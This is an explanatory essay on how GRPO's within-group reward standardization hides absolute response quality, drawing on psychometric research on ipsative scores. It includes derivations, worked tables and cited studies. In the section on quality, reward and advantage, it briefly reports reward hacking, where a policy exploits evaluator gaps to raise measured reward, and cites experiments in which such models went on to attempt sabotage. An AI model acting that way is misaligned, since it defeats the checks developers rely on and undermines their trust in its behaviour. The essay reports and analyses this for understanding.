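# What Within-Group Reward Standardization Hides About Absolute Behavior Quality

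## How a response is scored against its own group

Within-group reward standardization is a step in training many language models and some image generators. A training program samples several responses to one prompt from the model and gives each a numerical reward. It then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, divides the result by the group's standard deviation, and uses the resulting scores to update the model. These scores separate stronger responses from weaker ones within the group, but a group of poor responses can produce the same scores as a group of excellent ones.

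### From prompt to update

A large language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. It generates a response by drawing tokens at random from these probabilities, one after another, so a second attempt at the same prompt usually comes out differently. The model is therefore a policy, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Developers first train it to predict text that people have written, and later use reinforcement learning to train it on its own output. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models*, describe reinforcement learning as a loop: the policy generates responses, a reward function scores them, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to raise the expected reward, and the adjusted model generates the next batch. The loop requires only a score for each response,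 not a correct response to copy.

The adjustment acts on probabilities. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the policy gives to response y on prompt x. For each sampled response, the algorithm adds to the parameters θ a small multiple of

$$A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

The gradient term points toward parameters that make response *i* more probable. The advantage multiplies this term, setting the size of the update and reversing its direction when negative. REINFORCE, a method from 1992, uses the raw reward as the multiplier. This gives the right direction on average, but each estimate is very noisy, and *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents the later methods as successive repairs. One repair is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of what the policy ordinarily earns from that point, from the reward. A response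 then gets a positive advantage for doing better than usual and a negative one for doing worse. Baselines made advantages relative in this sense long before methods compared responses in groups.

### The group as its own baseline

The standard method for training chat assistants had been Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which gets its baseline from a second network called the value model or critic. The critic takes a partly written response and predicts the reward still to come. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek on a model for mathematics, gave two reasons for dropping the critic. It is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train, because the reward usually arrives only at the last token while the critic has to be accurate at every token. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for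 Small Search Agents* (2026) estimates that removing the critic saves roughly half of the training memory and compute.

The replacement was Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The policy answers the same prompt G times, an evaluator returns rewards R₁ to R_G, and each response gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(R_j - \mu)^2}$$

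Here μ is the group's mean reward and σ its standard deviation. Every token of a response receives the same advantage, so a good step in a response that scores below the mean is penalized as much as the mistake that lowered the score. The practitioners' handbook *What Broke & Why* (2026) summarizes the idea as "let a question's other answers be the baseline." Other methods without a critic also take their baseline from sampled responses, but GRPO differs from them by dividing by σ, as Shen and colleagues point out.

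DeepSeek drew 64 responses for each of about 144,000 questions. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

Two further parts of the method limit how far the policy moves. The first, which GRPO takes over from PPO, is clipping. Let ρ be the probability of a token under the policy now being updated, divided by its probability under the policy that produced the response. For each token the algorithm maximizes

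$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big)$$

where clip holds ρ between 1−ε and 1+ε. Once a token with a positive advantage has become more probable by the factor 1+ε, raising it further earns nothing, and the same holds in reverse for a negative advantage at 1−ε. One batch of responses therefore gives the model no incentive to move far from where it stood. The other part is the KL penalty, a charge for the policy's statistical distance from a reference policy, usually a frozen copy of the model from before this training. PPO recipes took the charge out of the reward. GRPO subtracts it separately, so it never passes through the standardization. The penalty registers how far the policy has moved, and a move toward worse responses costs as much as an equally long move toward better ones.

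By late 2026, group-based training is ordinary practice. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call GRPO the "workhorse" of training on reasoning tasks with checkable answers. *SpeCal* (2026) uses it as its base algorithm because it is so widely used, and nearly every run in *What Broke & Why* uses it. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained separate specialist models with GRPO, then merged their abilities into one model by distillation, which trains a model to match the outputs of others. The recipes for other open models in *Ministral 3* (2026) and *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) also use GRPO. Some current recipes keep only part of the formula. For example, the five runs in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) subtract the group mean but do not divide by the standard deviation, and they have no KL penalty. Less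 is public about closed models. Zhang and colleagues mention reinforcement learning as an ingredient of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but that alone doesn't show how its rewards are converted into advantages.

### Checkers and reward models

GRPO applies the same formula to rewards whether they are right or wrong, and whether they came from a simple program or another neural network.

Where a task has a checkable answer, the evaluator can be a program that compares the final result with the known one or runs a set of tests on submitted code. It usually returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Essays, advice and conversation have no such test, and for these developers have traditionally trained a reward model on human comparisons. People see two responses to one prompt and choose the better. The reward model then learns scores R such that

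$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(y_1) - R(y_2))}}$$

This formula depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. The training data therefore determine how far apart the scores of two responses to a prompt are, but not their absolute values, so a reward-model score of 2.3 means nothing by itself. Niu, He and colleagues (2026) add in *From Absolute to Relative* that such scores are unbounded and that their wide range can destabilize training.

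Standardization seems sensible when a reward's zero point is arbitrary, because little seems lost by discarding it. *DeepSeekMath* used a learned reward model, and one of its arguments for group-relative advantages was that they suit a model that is itself trained on comparisons. DeepSeek later used the same formula with checkable rewards for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The argument is weaker there, because passing a check has a meaning outside the group.

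Some evaluators fall between these two kinds. In the second training stage of *Ministral 3*, a language model judge checks each response against a list of criteria written for the prompt. The reward is the fraction of criteria that the response meets.

### The same advantages from different rewards

Suppose such a judge works with ten criteria and the policy answers one prompt four times. In one group, the responses meet one, two, three and four of the criteria, for a mean score of 0.25. In another, they meet seven, eight, nine and ten, for a mean of 0.85. Both groups have the same distances from the mean (−0.15, −0.05, 0.05 and 0.15) and therefore the same standard deviation, the square root of 0.0125, or about 0.112. Dividing each distance by the standard deviation gives the last column of the table. The third row shows a group of four almost tied responses scored by a finer-grained judge.

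| Raw rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.112 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.112 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0.70, 0.71, 0.72, 0.73 | 0.715 | 0.011 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

A response that meets four of ten criteria gets the strongest upward push in its group, while one that meets seven, in a group of better responses, gets an equally strong push downward.

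The coincidence is general. Take any group and replace each reward R by aR + b, with *a* greater than zero. The mean becomes aμ + b and the standard deviation becomes aσ, so the new advantage is

$$\frac{(aR_i + b) - (a\mu + b)}{a\sigma} = \frac{a(R_i - \mu)}{a\sigma} = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma} = A_i$$

The shift *b* disappears in the subtraction and the scale *a* in the division. A judge who marked every response three points lower, or who used a tenth of the scale, would produce exactly the same update from the same responses. (If all the rewards in a group are equal, σ is zero and the group has no ranking to teach.)

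Some prompts are much harder than others, so a reward of 0.4 may be excellent on one and poor on another. Comparing each response with other responses to the same prompt removes that difference, and the model can still learn which of its attempts at a hard problem came closest. But subtracting the group's mean reward removes the effect of a low mean whether the prompt was hard or the policy has got worse.

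With pass/fail rewards, it is possible to work out a group's pass rate from the individual advantages, because rewards limited to 0 and 1 can't all shift up or down while keeping the same differences between them. If one response in eight passes, the formula gives it an advantage of 2.65 and each of the seven failures −0.38. If seven pass, each gets 0.38 and the single failure gets −2.65. The average advantage doesn't reveal the pass rate, since it is zero in both groups, and how much a pass indicates about quality still depends on the checker.

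### Quality, reward and advantage

Three quantities are easy to confuse here. *Absolute quality* is how good a response is on a scale that is independent of the group and stays fixed during training, such as whether a proof holds or whether code does its job for the people who run it. Nothing in the training loop measures it directly. *Raw reward* is the score from the checker or reward model, which approximates quality with varying accuracy. *Advantage* is the reward standardized within the group, which training uses to raise or lower the response's probability.

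How accurately the raw reward measures a response's quality depends on the evaluator. A checker that looks only at the final answer gives full marks to a correct answer that rests on a bad argument. A policy under training can also find and widen such gaps, raising the measured reward without the improvement it was meant to measure. This is called reward hacking, and its effects may extend beyond the task. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments by MacDiarmid and others in production coding environments, in which models that learned to exploit the reward went on to misbehave more widely, including attempting sabotage. Converting raw rewards to advantages, by contrast, always removes the level and spread of the group's rewards, no matter how good the evaluator is.

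Raw rewards from different points in a run are comparable only if the evaluator stays the same. A frozen reward model makes them comparable, at least on the same prompts, because its arbitrary zero point stays fixed. Some recipes change the evaluator during training. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO that keeps retraining the reward model on the policy's newer responses, with a tenth of the data drawn from earlier ones. In *DeepSeek-V4*, the policy itself judges responses to hard-to-verify tasks using written criteria, and training improves its judging along with its answers. That may well make the judge more accurate, but a 0.8 late in the run may not mean the same thing as a 0.8 at the start.

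In every group whose rewards are not all equal, the advantages have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, whether the policy is improving or collapsing. Summary statistics of the advantages therefore cannot reveal a decline in absolute quality over a training run. It is less clear whether such a decline would happen at all, since each update favors the responses that scored best. If it did happen under a fixed and accurate evaluator, anyone who logged the average raw reward would see it drop, say from 0.85 to 0.25. A decline is harder to detect when the raw reward holds steady or climbs while quality falls.

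## What psychologists learned from scores relative to a person's own average

Psychologists have argued since the 1940s about test scores that have the same limitation as GRPO's advantages. Some personality questionnaires compare a person's traits only with one another, so the results show which trait is strongest in that person but not whether any trait is strong. Employers still used these scores to choose between job applicants. The dispute over that practice led to proofs of what the scores can't do, and to studies in which the same people answered in two formats.

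### Ipsative and normative scores

*An Analytical and Empirical Examination of Some Properties of Ipsative Measures* (Clemans, 1966) starts from three kinds of units that the psychologist Raymond Cattell distinguished in 1944. A raw score depends on no other score. A normative score depends on how other people did, such as a score one standard deviation above the average test taker's. An ipsative score, from the Latin *ipse* ("himself"), depends on the same person's other scores. Normative scores are relative too, but everyone has the same comparison group, so two people's scores can be compared.

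Cattell used "ipsative" for scores centered on the individual's own mean, as Jackson and Alwin (1980) note in *Factor Analysis of Ipsative Measures*. Clemans used the term more broadly for any table of scores in which each person's scores add up to the same total. Centered scores meet this definition because each person's total is zero. Scores from a questionnaire that gives everyone the same number of points to distribute also meet it.

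Abdi (2022), in *Ipsative Data*, gives an example that uses GRPO's exact operation. Six raters score five items. One gives 9, 10, 9, 8 and 10 (mean 9.2), another gives 10, 15, 10, 5 and 15 (mean 11), and a third gives 4, 5, 4, 3 and 5 (mean 4.2). Subtracting each rater's mean and dividing by their standard deviation turns all three sets of ratings into −0.27, 1.07, −0.27, −1.60 and 1.07.

This calculation helps if the raters' averages differ only because some mark more strictly than others. If the raters share a scale and really disagree about how good the items are, it removes that disagreement. The ratings alone don't show which is the case. Abdi analyzed the data both as normative and as ipsative, looking for the direction in which the raters differed most. In the normative analysis, the main difference was between the rater with the highest ratings and the rater with the lowest. In the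 ipsative analysis, it was between raters who preferred the first and fourth items and raters who preferred the other three, and the highest and lowest raters were in the same group.

### A questionnaire scored by hand

Forced-choice questionnaires yield ipsative scores even though nobody subtracts a mean. They present statements in blocks, with each statement in a block measuring a different trait. *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires* (Brown and Maydeu-Olivares, 2012) uses a block of four statements about relaxing easily, being careful over detail, enjoying work with others and setting high standards for oneself. The respondent marks the statement that is most like them and the one that is least like them. The trait for the "most" statement gets two points, the trait for the "least" statement gets none, and the other two traits get one each. The points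 in every block therefore add up to four, whatever the respondent answers.

Suppose two people, Ruth and Tom, answer a questionnaire with three such blocks. The table shows how strongly each of them agrees with every statement on a scale from 0 to 10, though the questionnaire doesn't collect these ratings. The four numbers in each cell are for the calm, careful, sociable and ambitious statements, in that order.

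| Block | Ruth's agreement | Tom's agreement | Points for either of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7, 9, 6, 8 | 2, 4, 1, 3 | 1, 2, 0, 1 |
| 2 | 7, 9, 6, 10 | 2, 4, 1, 5 | 1, 1, 0, 2 |
| 3 | 5, 9, 6, 8 | 0, 4, 1, 3 | 0, 2, 1, 1 |
| Total | | | 2, 5, 1, 4 |

Tom agrees with every statement five points less than Ruth does. Both make the same choices and get the same profile, with careful first, then ambitious, calm and sociable. Yet Ruth agrees more with the statements about her weakest trait than Tom does with any statement. Gordon Allport and Philip Vernon warned of this case well before Cattell coined his term, in the manual for their *Study of Values*, a test of six kinds of values. Clemans quotes their warning that a generally apathetic person's highest value may be weaker than the lowest value of a person who holds all six strongly.

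Ipsative scores can also put two people in the wrong order. Clemans invented ten graduate students with four attributes and put the attributes that varied on a common scale with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. On a qualifying examination, one student scored 58 and another 50. Clemans then added a constant to each student's scores, chosen so that they totaled 100, and the two examination scores became 23.5 and 29.2. The student who had scored 58 had even higher scores on two other attributes, which pulled the examination score down.

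The fourth attribute in this example was the same for all ten students, since all were in their first year. After the conversion, it varied more than any other attribute and measured the students' general level in reverse. The student with the lowest total over the four attributes got the highest score on it, 35, and the student with the highest total got the lowest, 14.5.

### What a fixed total does to the statistics

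Let Y₁ to Y_k be a person's scores on k scales, with the same total *c* for everyone. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together across people, and a constant doesn't rise or fall with anything. Hence, for any scale *i*,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{Cov}(Y_i, Y_j) = \mathrm{Cov}\Big(Y_i,\ \sum_{j=1}^{k} Y_j\Big) = \mathrm{Cov}(Y_i, c) = 0$$

The sum on the left adds up one row of the covariance matrix, the table of covariances between all pairs of scales. Each row includes the scale's covariance with itself, which is its variance and is positive if the scale varies at all. The other entries in the row must add up to the negative of that variance.

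Suppose now that all k scales have the same variance *v*, and write r̄ for the average correlation between two different scales. The whole table holds k variances and k(k−1) other entries, and its total is zero:

$$kv + k(k-1)\,\bar r\, v = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \bar r = -\frac{1}{k-1}$$

With three scales the average correlation is −0.5, with sixteen about −0.07 and with thirty about −0.03. The scoring method produces these values regardless of the traits being measured. Clemans also proved that if the raw scales have equal variances and every pair correlates equally, then every pair of the k centered scales correlates at exactly −1/(k−1), whether the original correlation was 0 or 0.8. Centering removes any tendency of people to score high or low on everything at once.

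The same step works for a criterion Z outside the test, such as job performance or school grades:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{Cov}(Y_j, Z) = \mathrm{Cov}(c, Z) = 0$$

If some scales go with good performance, others must go with bad performance, even when every trait in the test helps.

Clemans used six test scores to predict the two-year grades of 129 students who entered the University of Washington in 1953. The best weighted combination of the raw scores correlated with grades at 0.591, and the best combination of the ipsative versions at 0.470. The share of the variance in grades that the tests accounted for fell from about 35% to 22%. The raw vocabulary score alone predicted grades better than all six ipsative scores together.

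The individual tests' correlations with grades changed more than the combination's did. Raw scores in mechanical knowledge had almost no correlation with grades (−0.018), but ipsative scores correlated at −0.369, the strongest of the six tests. A student with a high *relative* score in mechanical knowledge tended to have low scores in vocabulary and social studies, which did matter for grades. Of the fifteen correlations between tests, one was negative before the conversion and eleven were negative after it.

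### The same people in two formats

Johnson, Wood and Blinkhorn applied this criticism to occupational tests in 1988, with evidence from several of them. According to Brown and Maydeu-Olivares, the three argued that correlations between ipsative scales and job performance are partly spurious, because negative correlations must offset the positive ones. They also argued that such tests appear more reliable than they are. Because the scales depend on one another, consistent answers on one scale produce some consistency on the rest.

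Meade (2004), in *Psychometric problems and issues involved with creating and using ipsative measures*, compared job applicants' ratings, their forced choices, and a version of the ratings made ipsative by subtracting each person's own average. The correlations between scales and the selection decisions differed greatly among the three. Forced-choice scores differed from the converted ratings because forced choice links the statements within each block as well as the totals. GRPO's advantages resemble the converted ratings, since the evaluator scores each response before GRPO subtracts the group average.

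Brown and Maydeu-Olivares give the clearest figures on how much information about people's overall levels is lost. They had 610 people complete a questionnaire for sales and customer service staff, with 16 scales and 32 blocks of four statements. Each person rated every statement from 1 to 5 and also picked the "most" and "least" statement in each block. They expressed every scale in standard deviations from the sample mean, then averaged each person's 16 scores. These personal averages ranged from −1.56 to 1.44 on the ratings, but only from −0.13 to 0.12 on the forced choices. People who rated themselves high on nearly everything therefore had almost the same forced-choice average as people who rated themselves low.

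The two versions agreed more closely on the order of people on single scales. The correlation between a scale's two versions ranged from 0.50 to 0.73, with a median of 0.68. In a separate sample of 219 call center operators, the authors compared scores with the bonus each operator had earned. With the ratings, every significant correlation was positive. With the ipsative scores, flexibility correlated with the bonus at −0.21 and persuasiveness at −0.14. An employer who relied on the ipsative correlations would have marked applicants down for these two traits, though nothing in the ratings justified doing so.

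### The case for relative scores

Defenders of ipsative tests could point out that ratings have problems too. Some people agree with any statement on a questionnaire, some avoid the ends of the scale, and managers who like an employee tend to rate them highly on everything. These habits all shift a person's overall level, so forced choice removes them when it removes that level. In a 2007 study by Dave Bartram that Brown and Maydeu-Olivares cite, managers judged workplace behavior in both formats, and forced choice raised the correlations with related personal attributes by up to half. In 1996, Bartram had described ipsativity as an unwanted side effect of a format that test makers chose to control bias.

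Applicants also have reason to exaggerate. Forced-choice blocks of equally flattering statements are meant to limit this, because applicants can't claim every statement. Brown's *Personality Assessment, Forced-Choice* lists studies for and against whether they do, and calls the findings inconclusive.

Helen Baron's defense, also from 1996, was about the number of scales. With thirty or more relatively independent traits, few people are high on nearly all of them or low on nearly all of them. Most personal averages then lie close together, and subtracting them changes little. A short calculation shows how much depends on the word "independent". If the raw scales have equal variances and each pair correlates at *a*, then a raw score and its centered version correlate at

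$$\sqrt{(1-a)\,\frac{k-1}{k}}$$

For thirty independent scales, the correlation between a scale's raw and centered scores is 0.98, so centering is nearly harmless. If the scales correlate at 0.5, it drops to 0.70, and adding more scales cannot raise it above 0.71. Baron's defense therefore holds for a broad personality inventory but not for a set of measures that mostly rise and fall together.

Some of the trouble comes from the fixed total rather than the forced choice. Quasi-ipsative questionnaires keep the forced choice but let totals vary to some extent. Salgado, Anderson and Tauriz (2015) pooled the research on job performance in *The validity of ipsative and quasi-ipsative forced-choice personality inventories* and found that quasi-ipsative questionnaires predicted it substantially better than fully ipsative ones.

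### How choices can reveal a level

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares think that the fault lies in the scoring, which treats a rank within a block as if it were an amount. Their remedy comes from item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that link the answer to each question with the trait behind it. They start from an idea that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. Each statement has some psychological value for the respondent (here, how well it fits them), and the respondent picks the statement with the higher value. The value of statement *i*, which measures trait *a*, is

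$$t_i = \mu_i + \lambda_i\,\eta_a + \varepsilon_i$$

where η_a is the person's level on the trait, λ_i the strength with which the statement reflects it, μ_i the statement's average appeal, and ε_i a remainder specific to the statement. If statement *m* measures trait *b*, the probability of choosing *i* over *m* is

$$P(i \succ m) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_m + \lambda_i\eta_a - \lambda_m\eta_b}{\sqrt{\psi_i^2 + \psi_m^2}}\right)$$

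Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, and ψ² is the variance of each remainder.

If all of a person's traits rise by the same amount *d*, as in the step from Tom to Ruth, the numerator changes by (λ_i − λ_m)*d*. If the two statements reflect their traits equally strongly, the change is zero, and no amount of data from such pairs will reveal the person's general level. If one statement counts against its trait, as "I miss important details" does for carefulness, its λ is negative and the two effects add up. A person who is high on everything will then reject the negative statement far more often than someone who is low on everything. The general level can therefore be recovered from pairs of statements with different λ, together with estimates of μ and λ from a large sample of other people.

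A simulation by Hontangas, Leenen and colleagues (2016), in *Traditional scores versus IRT estimates on forced-choice tests*, supports this. They generated 5,000 artificial respondents with known levels on four traits and tried many questionnaire designs. Across all designs, traditional point scores correlated with the true levels at 0.71 and IRT estimates at 0.80. These correlations were 0.67 and 0.74 when every statement was positive, and 0.80 and 0.91 when the questionnaire mixed positive and negative statements, some of them in the same block. The choice of statements made more difference than the choice of scoring method.

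On the real questionnaire, whose statements were all positive, the recovery was partial. With IRT scoring of the forced choices, personal averages, which had barely varied before, ranged from −1.22 to 1.03, nearly as wide a range as the ratings gave. IRT scoring also removed the significant negative correlations with the operators' bonuses. But it hardly improved the agreement between the order of people on a single scale and their ratings, raising the median correlation only from 0.68 to 0.70. Ratings contain the habits that forced choice is meant to remove, so perfect agreement isn't the goal. Still, Brown and Maydeu-Olivares's conclusion that IRT scores are "free from the problems of ipsative data" is stronger than this result supports.

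In *It's All Relative*, Chawota, Speer and colleagues (2026) compared matched forced-choice and rating measures in 49 independent samples. Correlations between scales were meaningfully lower with forced choice, which is the sign of an ipsative constraint, though most measures were only partly ipsative. IRT scoring weakened the effect, but it disappeared completely only when some blocks contained statements of unequal desirability. More ipsative measures had poorer construct validity (they reflected the intended traits less well), but their averages also shifted less when people faked. These two findings are linked because a block with one flattering and one unflattering statement provides information about a person's level but also gives applicants an obvious way to look better.

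### From people to prompts

In GRPO, the prompt stands where the person stood and the sampled responses stand where the scales stood.

| Questionnaire | GRPO |
|---|---|
| One person | One prompt at one point in training |
| k scales | G sampled responses |
| Trait level on a shared scale | Raw reward |
| The person's average over all scales | The group's mean reward |
| Score minus the person's average | Reward minus the group mean, which GRPO then divides by the standard deviation |
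| Outside criterion, such as job performance | Anything that is the same for the whole group, such as the training step |

The same derivations apply to the advantages in a group because they add up to zero. All G responses come from the same policy and their order is arbitrary, so every pair of advantages has the same correlation across prompts. With eight responses, it is −1/7, or about −0.14, even if differences in prompt difficulty make the raw rewards strongly and positively correlated. The correlation is negative because a higher reward for one response raises the group average and so lowers the other centered scores. If one of eight responses had earned 0.8 more reward, its centered score would be 0.7 higher and each of the other seven would be 0.1 lower.

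The result about outside criteria is stricter for a group of responses than for a questionnaire. In a questionnaire, one scale can correlate positively with job performance as long as others offset it. But the positions in a group of responses are interchangeable, so each position's covariance with a group-wide quantity must be zero. Advantages are therefore uncorrelated with the prompt's difficulty, the training step, and the policy's average quality at that step.

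Clemans's attribute that never varied also has a counterpart in within-group reward standardization. Suppose the policy produces a response with a reward of 0.5 early in training and an identical one later. Early on, the other responses in its group receive 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, so its advantage is 1.63. Later, the others receive 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, so its advantage is −1.63. Someone who read the advantage as a grade would conclude that the response had become much worse.

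Baron's defense does not apply here, because responses to one prompt resemble scales that rise and fall together. An easy prompt raises the rewards of all its responses. If differences between prompts account for 80% of the variance in rewards, *a* in the formula above is 0.8, and a reward and its centered version correlate at 0.42 for groups of eight. Groups of 64, the size that *DeepSeekMath* used, raise the correlation only to 0.44, because a larger group gives a more accurate estimate of the prompt's mean but centering still subtracts that mean.

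The analogy with GRPO is imperfect, and some of the differences favor GRPO. Questionnaires compare different traits, and the average of someone's calmness and ambition is an odd quantity, so little is lost by subtracting it. Responses to one prompt are repeated samples of one behavior, and their average reward estimates how well the policy handles that prompt, so GRPO subtracts a more meaningful quantity. But GRPO's scores are easier to compare, because one evaluator scores all the responses in a group on the same scale, while psychologists must first put different scales in common units.

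Clemans observed that raw scores can always be converted to ipsative ones, but ipsative scores don't contain enough information to recover the raw ones. A forced-choice test never collects raw scores, whereas a GRPO run computes them before standardizing, so its developers can keep them. The exception is when rewards are win rates among a group's own responses, the strictest ipsative case, because then there are no raw scores to keep. The closest equivalent in training to Brown and Maydeu-Olivares's repair is a reference point from outside the group, such as a response of known quality.

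The most important difference is how the numbers are used. A personality profile is a report, and it does harm when a manager uses it to compare two applicants. An advantage is only a weight in an update, and the relative standing of eight responses may be enough to determine which ones to make more probable.

The psychometric results support the same rule for trait scores and standardized rewards. Ipsative scores are sound for comparing traits within one person or responses to one prompt, but not for comparing different people or prompts, or the same one at different times. If Ruth's answers fell to match Tom's over ten years, her profile would not change. Comparing average advantages from two points in a training run likewise can't show whether the responses got better or worse.

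Training does combine units, though, because each update sums the weighted gradients from many prompts, and groups of poor responses count as much as groups of excellent ones. Whether that sum still points toward higher reward depends on the mathematics of the gradient.

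## Subtracting the group mean

If training only subtracts the group mean, the update still points toward higher expected reward. Centering removes the level of the rewards from every advantage, but the direction of improvement doesn't depend on that level. Bay and Yearick write that this half of GRPO's formula "needs little controversy", and the proof for expected reward takes a few lines. Concluding that the responses themselves get better requires further assumptions.

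### Why the baseline drops out

Write g(y) for the gradient term ∇ log π(y|x) in the update. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to one whatever the parameters are, so raising some of them must lower others. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the gradient terms therefore cancel. With π(y) as shorthand for π(y|x),

$$\mathbb{E}[g(y)] = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi(y)}{\pi(y)} = \nabla_\theta \Big[\sum_y \pi(y)\Big] = 0$$

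because the sum in brackets is always one.

Now subtract a constant *b* from every reward. With J for the expected reward on the prompt,

$$\mathbb{E}[(R - b)\,g] = \mathbb{E}[R\,g] - b\,\mathbb{E}[g] = \mathbb{E}[R\,g] = \nabla_\theta J$$

Baselines of 0, 0.85 and −1000 all give the same expected update. The baseline may differ from prompt to prompt, as long as it doesn't depend on the response being compared. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) expresses the policy gradient as the covariance between the reward and the gradient term, a form close to the psychometric one. Adding a constant to the reward leaves that covariance unchanged.

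The group mean breaks the condition, because it includes the reward of the response under comparison. "You are graded on a curve that includes your own score", in the words of *What Broke & Why*. The damage is easy to calculate. The other G−1 responses are independent draws, so their share of the mean drops out like any other baseline. The response's own share, R_i/G, remains:

$$\mathbb{E}[(R_i - \mu)\,g_i] = \mathbb{E}[R_i\,g_i] - \tfrac{1}{G}\,\mathbb{E}[R_i\,g_i] = \Big(1 - \tfrac{1}{G}\Big)\nabla_\theta J$$

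Subtracting the group mean shortens the expected gradient by an eighth with groups of eight and by a sixty-fourth with groups of 64. The direction stays the same, so a slightly higher learning rate makes up the difference. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) avoids the shrinkage by comparing each response only with the mean of the others. In a group of G responses, its advantages are exactly G/(G−1) times the centered ones, which is why *Le Critique* (2026) describes the bias of the group mean as "luckily not too problematic". *Dr. Kernel* (2026), a paper on training models to write GPU code over several turns, derives the same factor for the group at each turn. If groups differ in size, the factor differs too, and prompts with larger groups count for slightly more.

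Real training systems depart from the proof's assumptions in two ways. Many of them generate responses with one program and update the model with another, and the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Developers correct for the mismatch by weighting each gradient term with a ratio of probabilities, and they usually clip that ratio. Han and Hu show that the weighted terms then no longer average to zero, so adding a constant to all rewards would change the expected update. Subtracting the group mean removes this error, though clipping token by token still leaves a different bias.

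Some recipes discard groups in which all responses earn the same reward. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that in the remaining groups, the advantage of a correct response is too low on average if the policy solves the prompt less than half the time. But the discarded groups would have contributed zero gradient, so leaving them out changes how much weight a prompt gets but not the direction of its expected update.

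If the baseline makes no difference on average, the reason to subtract one must lie in the individual updates. With pass/fail rewards and no baseline, as Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2026), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, point out, failed responses have a reward of zero and vanish from the update altogether. With the mean of the other responses as the baseline, the update is proportional to

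$$\hat\rho\,(1-\hat\rho)\,\big(\bar g_{\text{pass}} - \bar g_{\text{fail}}\big)$$

where ρ̂ is the group's pass rate and the bars denote averages over the passing and failing responses. The failures now supply half of the comparison.

### How fast quality changes

So far the argument concerns reward. To see what happens to quality, take the simplest possible policy, which has one prompt and a finite list of responses. Each response has its own freely adjustable number, or logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Let training use the natural gradient, which measures the length of a step by how much the probabilities change and not by how much the parameters do. For this policy, according to a lemma in *No Free Lunch* (2025), a natural-gradient step simply adds the learning rate times the advantage to each logit. In continuous time, the probability p_i of response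 *i* then follows

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i A_i, \qquad A_i = R_i - \sum_j p_j R_j$$

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) identifies this as the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory, in which types spread through a population when they do better than average. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) had already made the connection for neural network policies.

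Now give each response a fixed quality q_i, which may or may not equal its reward. The expected quality is Q = Σ p_i q_i, and it changes at the rate

$$\frac{dQ}{dt} = \sum_i q_i \frac{dp_i}{dt} = \sum_i p_i A_i q_i = \mathrm{Cov}(A, q)$$

The last step holds because the advantages average zero. The result is part of the Price equation from biology, which *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) compares with policy-gradient learning. In that equation, the average of a trait changes by its covariance with reproductive success, plus a term for changes during copying. A response has the same quality each time the policy produces it, so the copying term is zero here.

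If the reward is the true quality, then A_i is q_i − Q and the covariance becomes the variance of quality, which is never negative. Quality therefore rises unless the responses are all equally good, and its average level doesn't affect the rate. For example, quality rises at a rate of 0.0125 whether four equally likely responses meet one, two, three and four of ten criteria or seven, eight, nine and ten. For this policy, a natural-gradient step of size η multiplies each probability by e^{ηR} and rescales the results to add up to one, and quality keeps increasing as η grows.

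The ordinary gradient changes each logit in proportion to p_i A_i, so common responses have more influence. If reward equals quality, Q then changes at the rate Σ p_i²(q_i − Q)², which is still never negative. In a real network, expected reward J also can't fall if training follows its exact gradient in small enough steps. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) notes that dJ/dt then equals the squared length of that gradient. Centering therefore cannot by itself make expected reward fall under these conditions.

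### What has to go wrong for quality to fall

Within a group, worse responses can earn higher rewards. *TRUER* (2026) describes a case from training without an answer key, where the majority answer among the samples counts as correct. Of 32 responses, 18 share a wrong answer, 10 give the right one and four give other wrong answers. The 18 earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. If these shares are the policy's probabilities, the covariance between advantage and correctness is −0.18, so training makes the right answer rarer and the majority's wrong answer more common.

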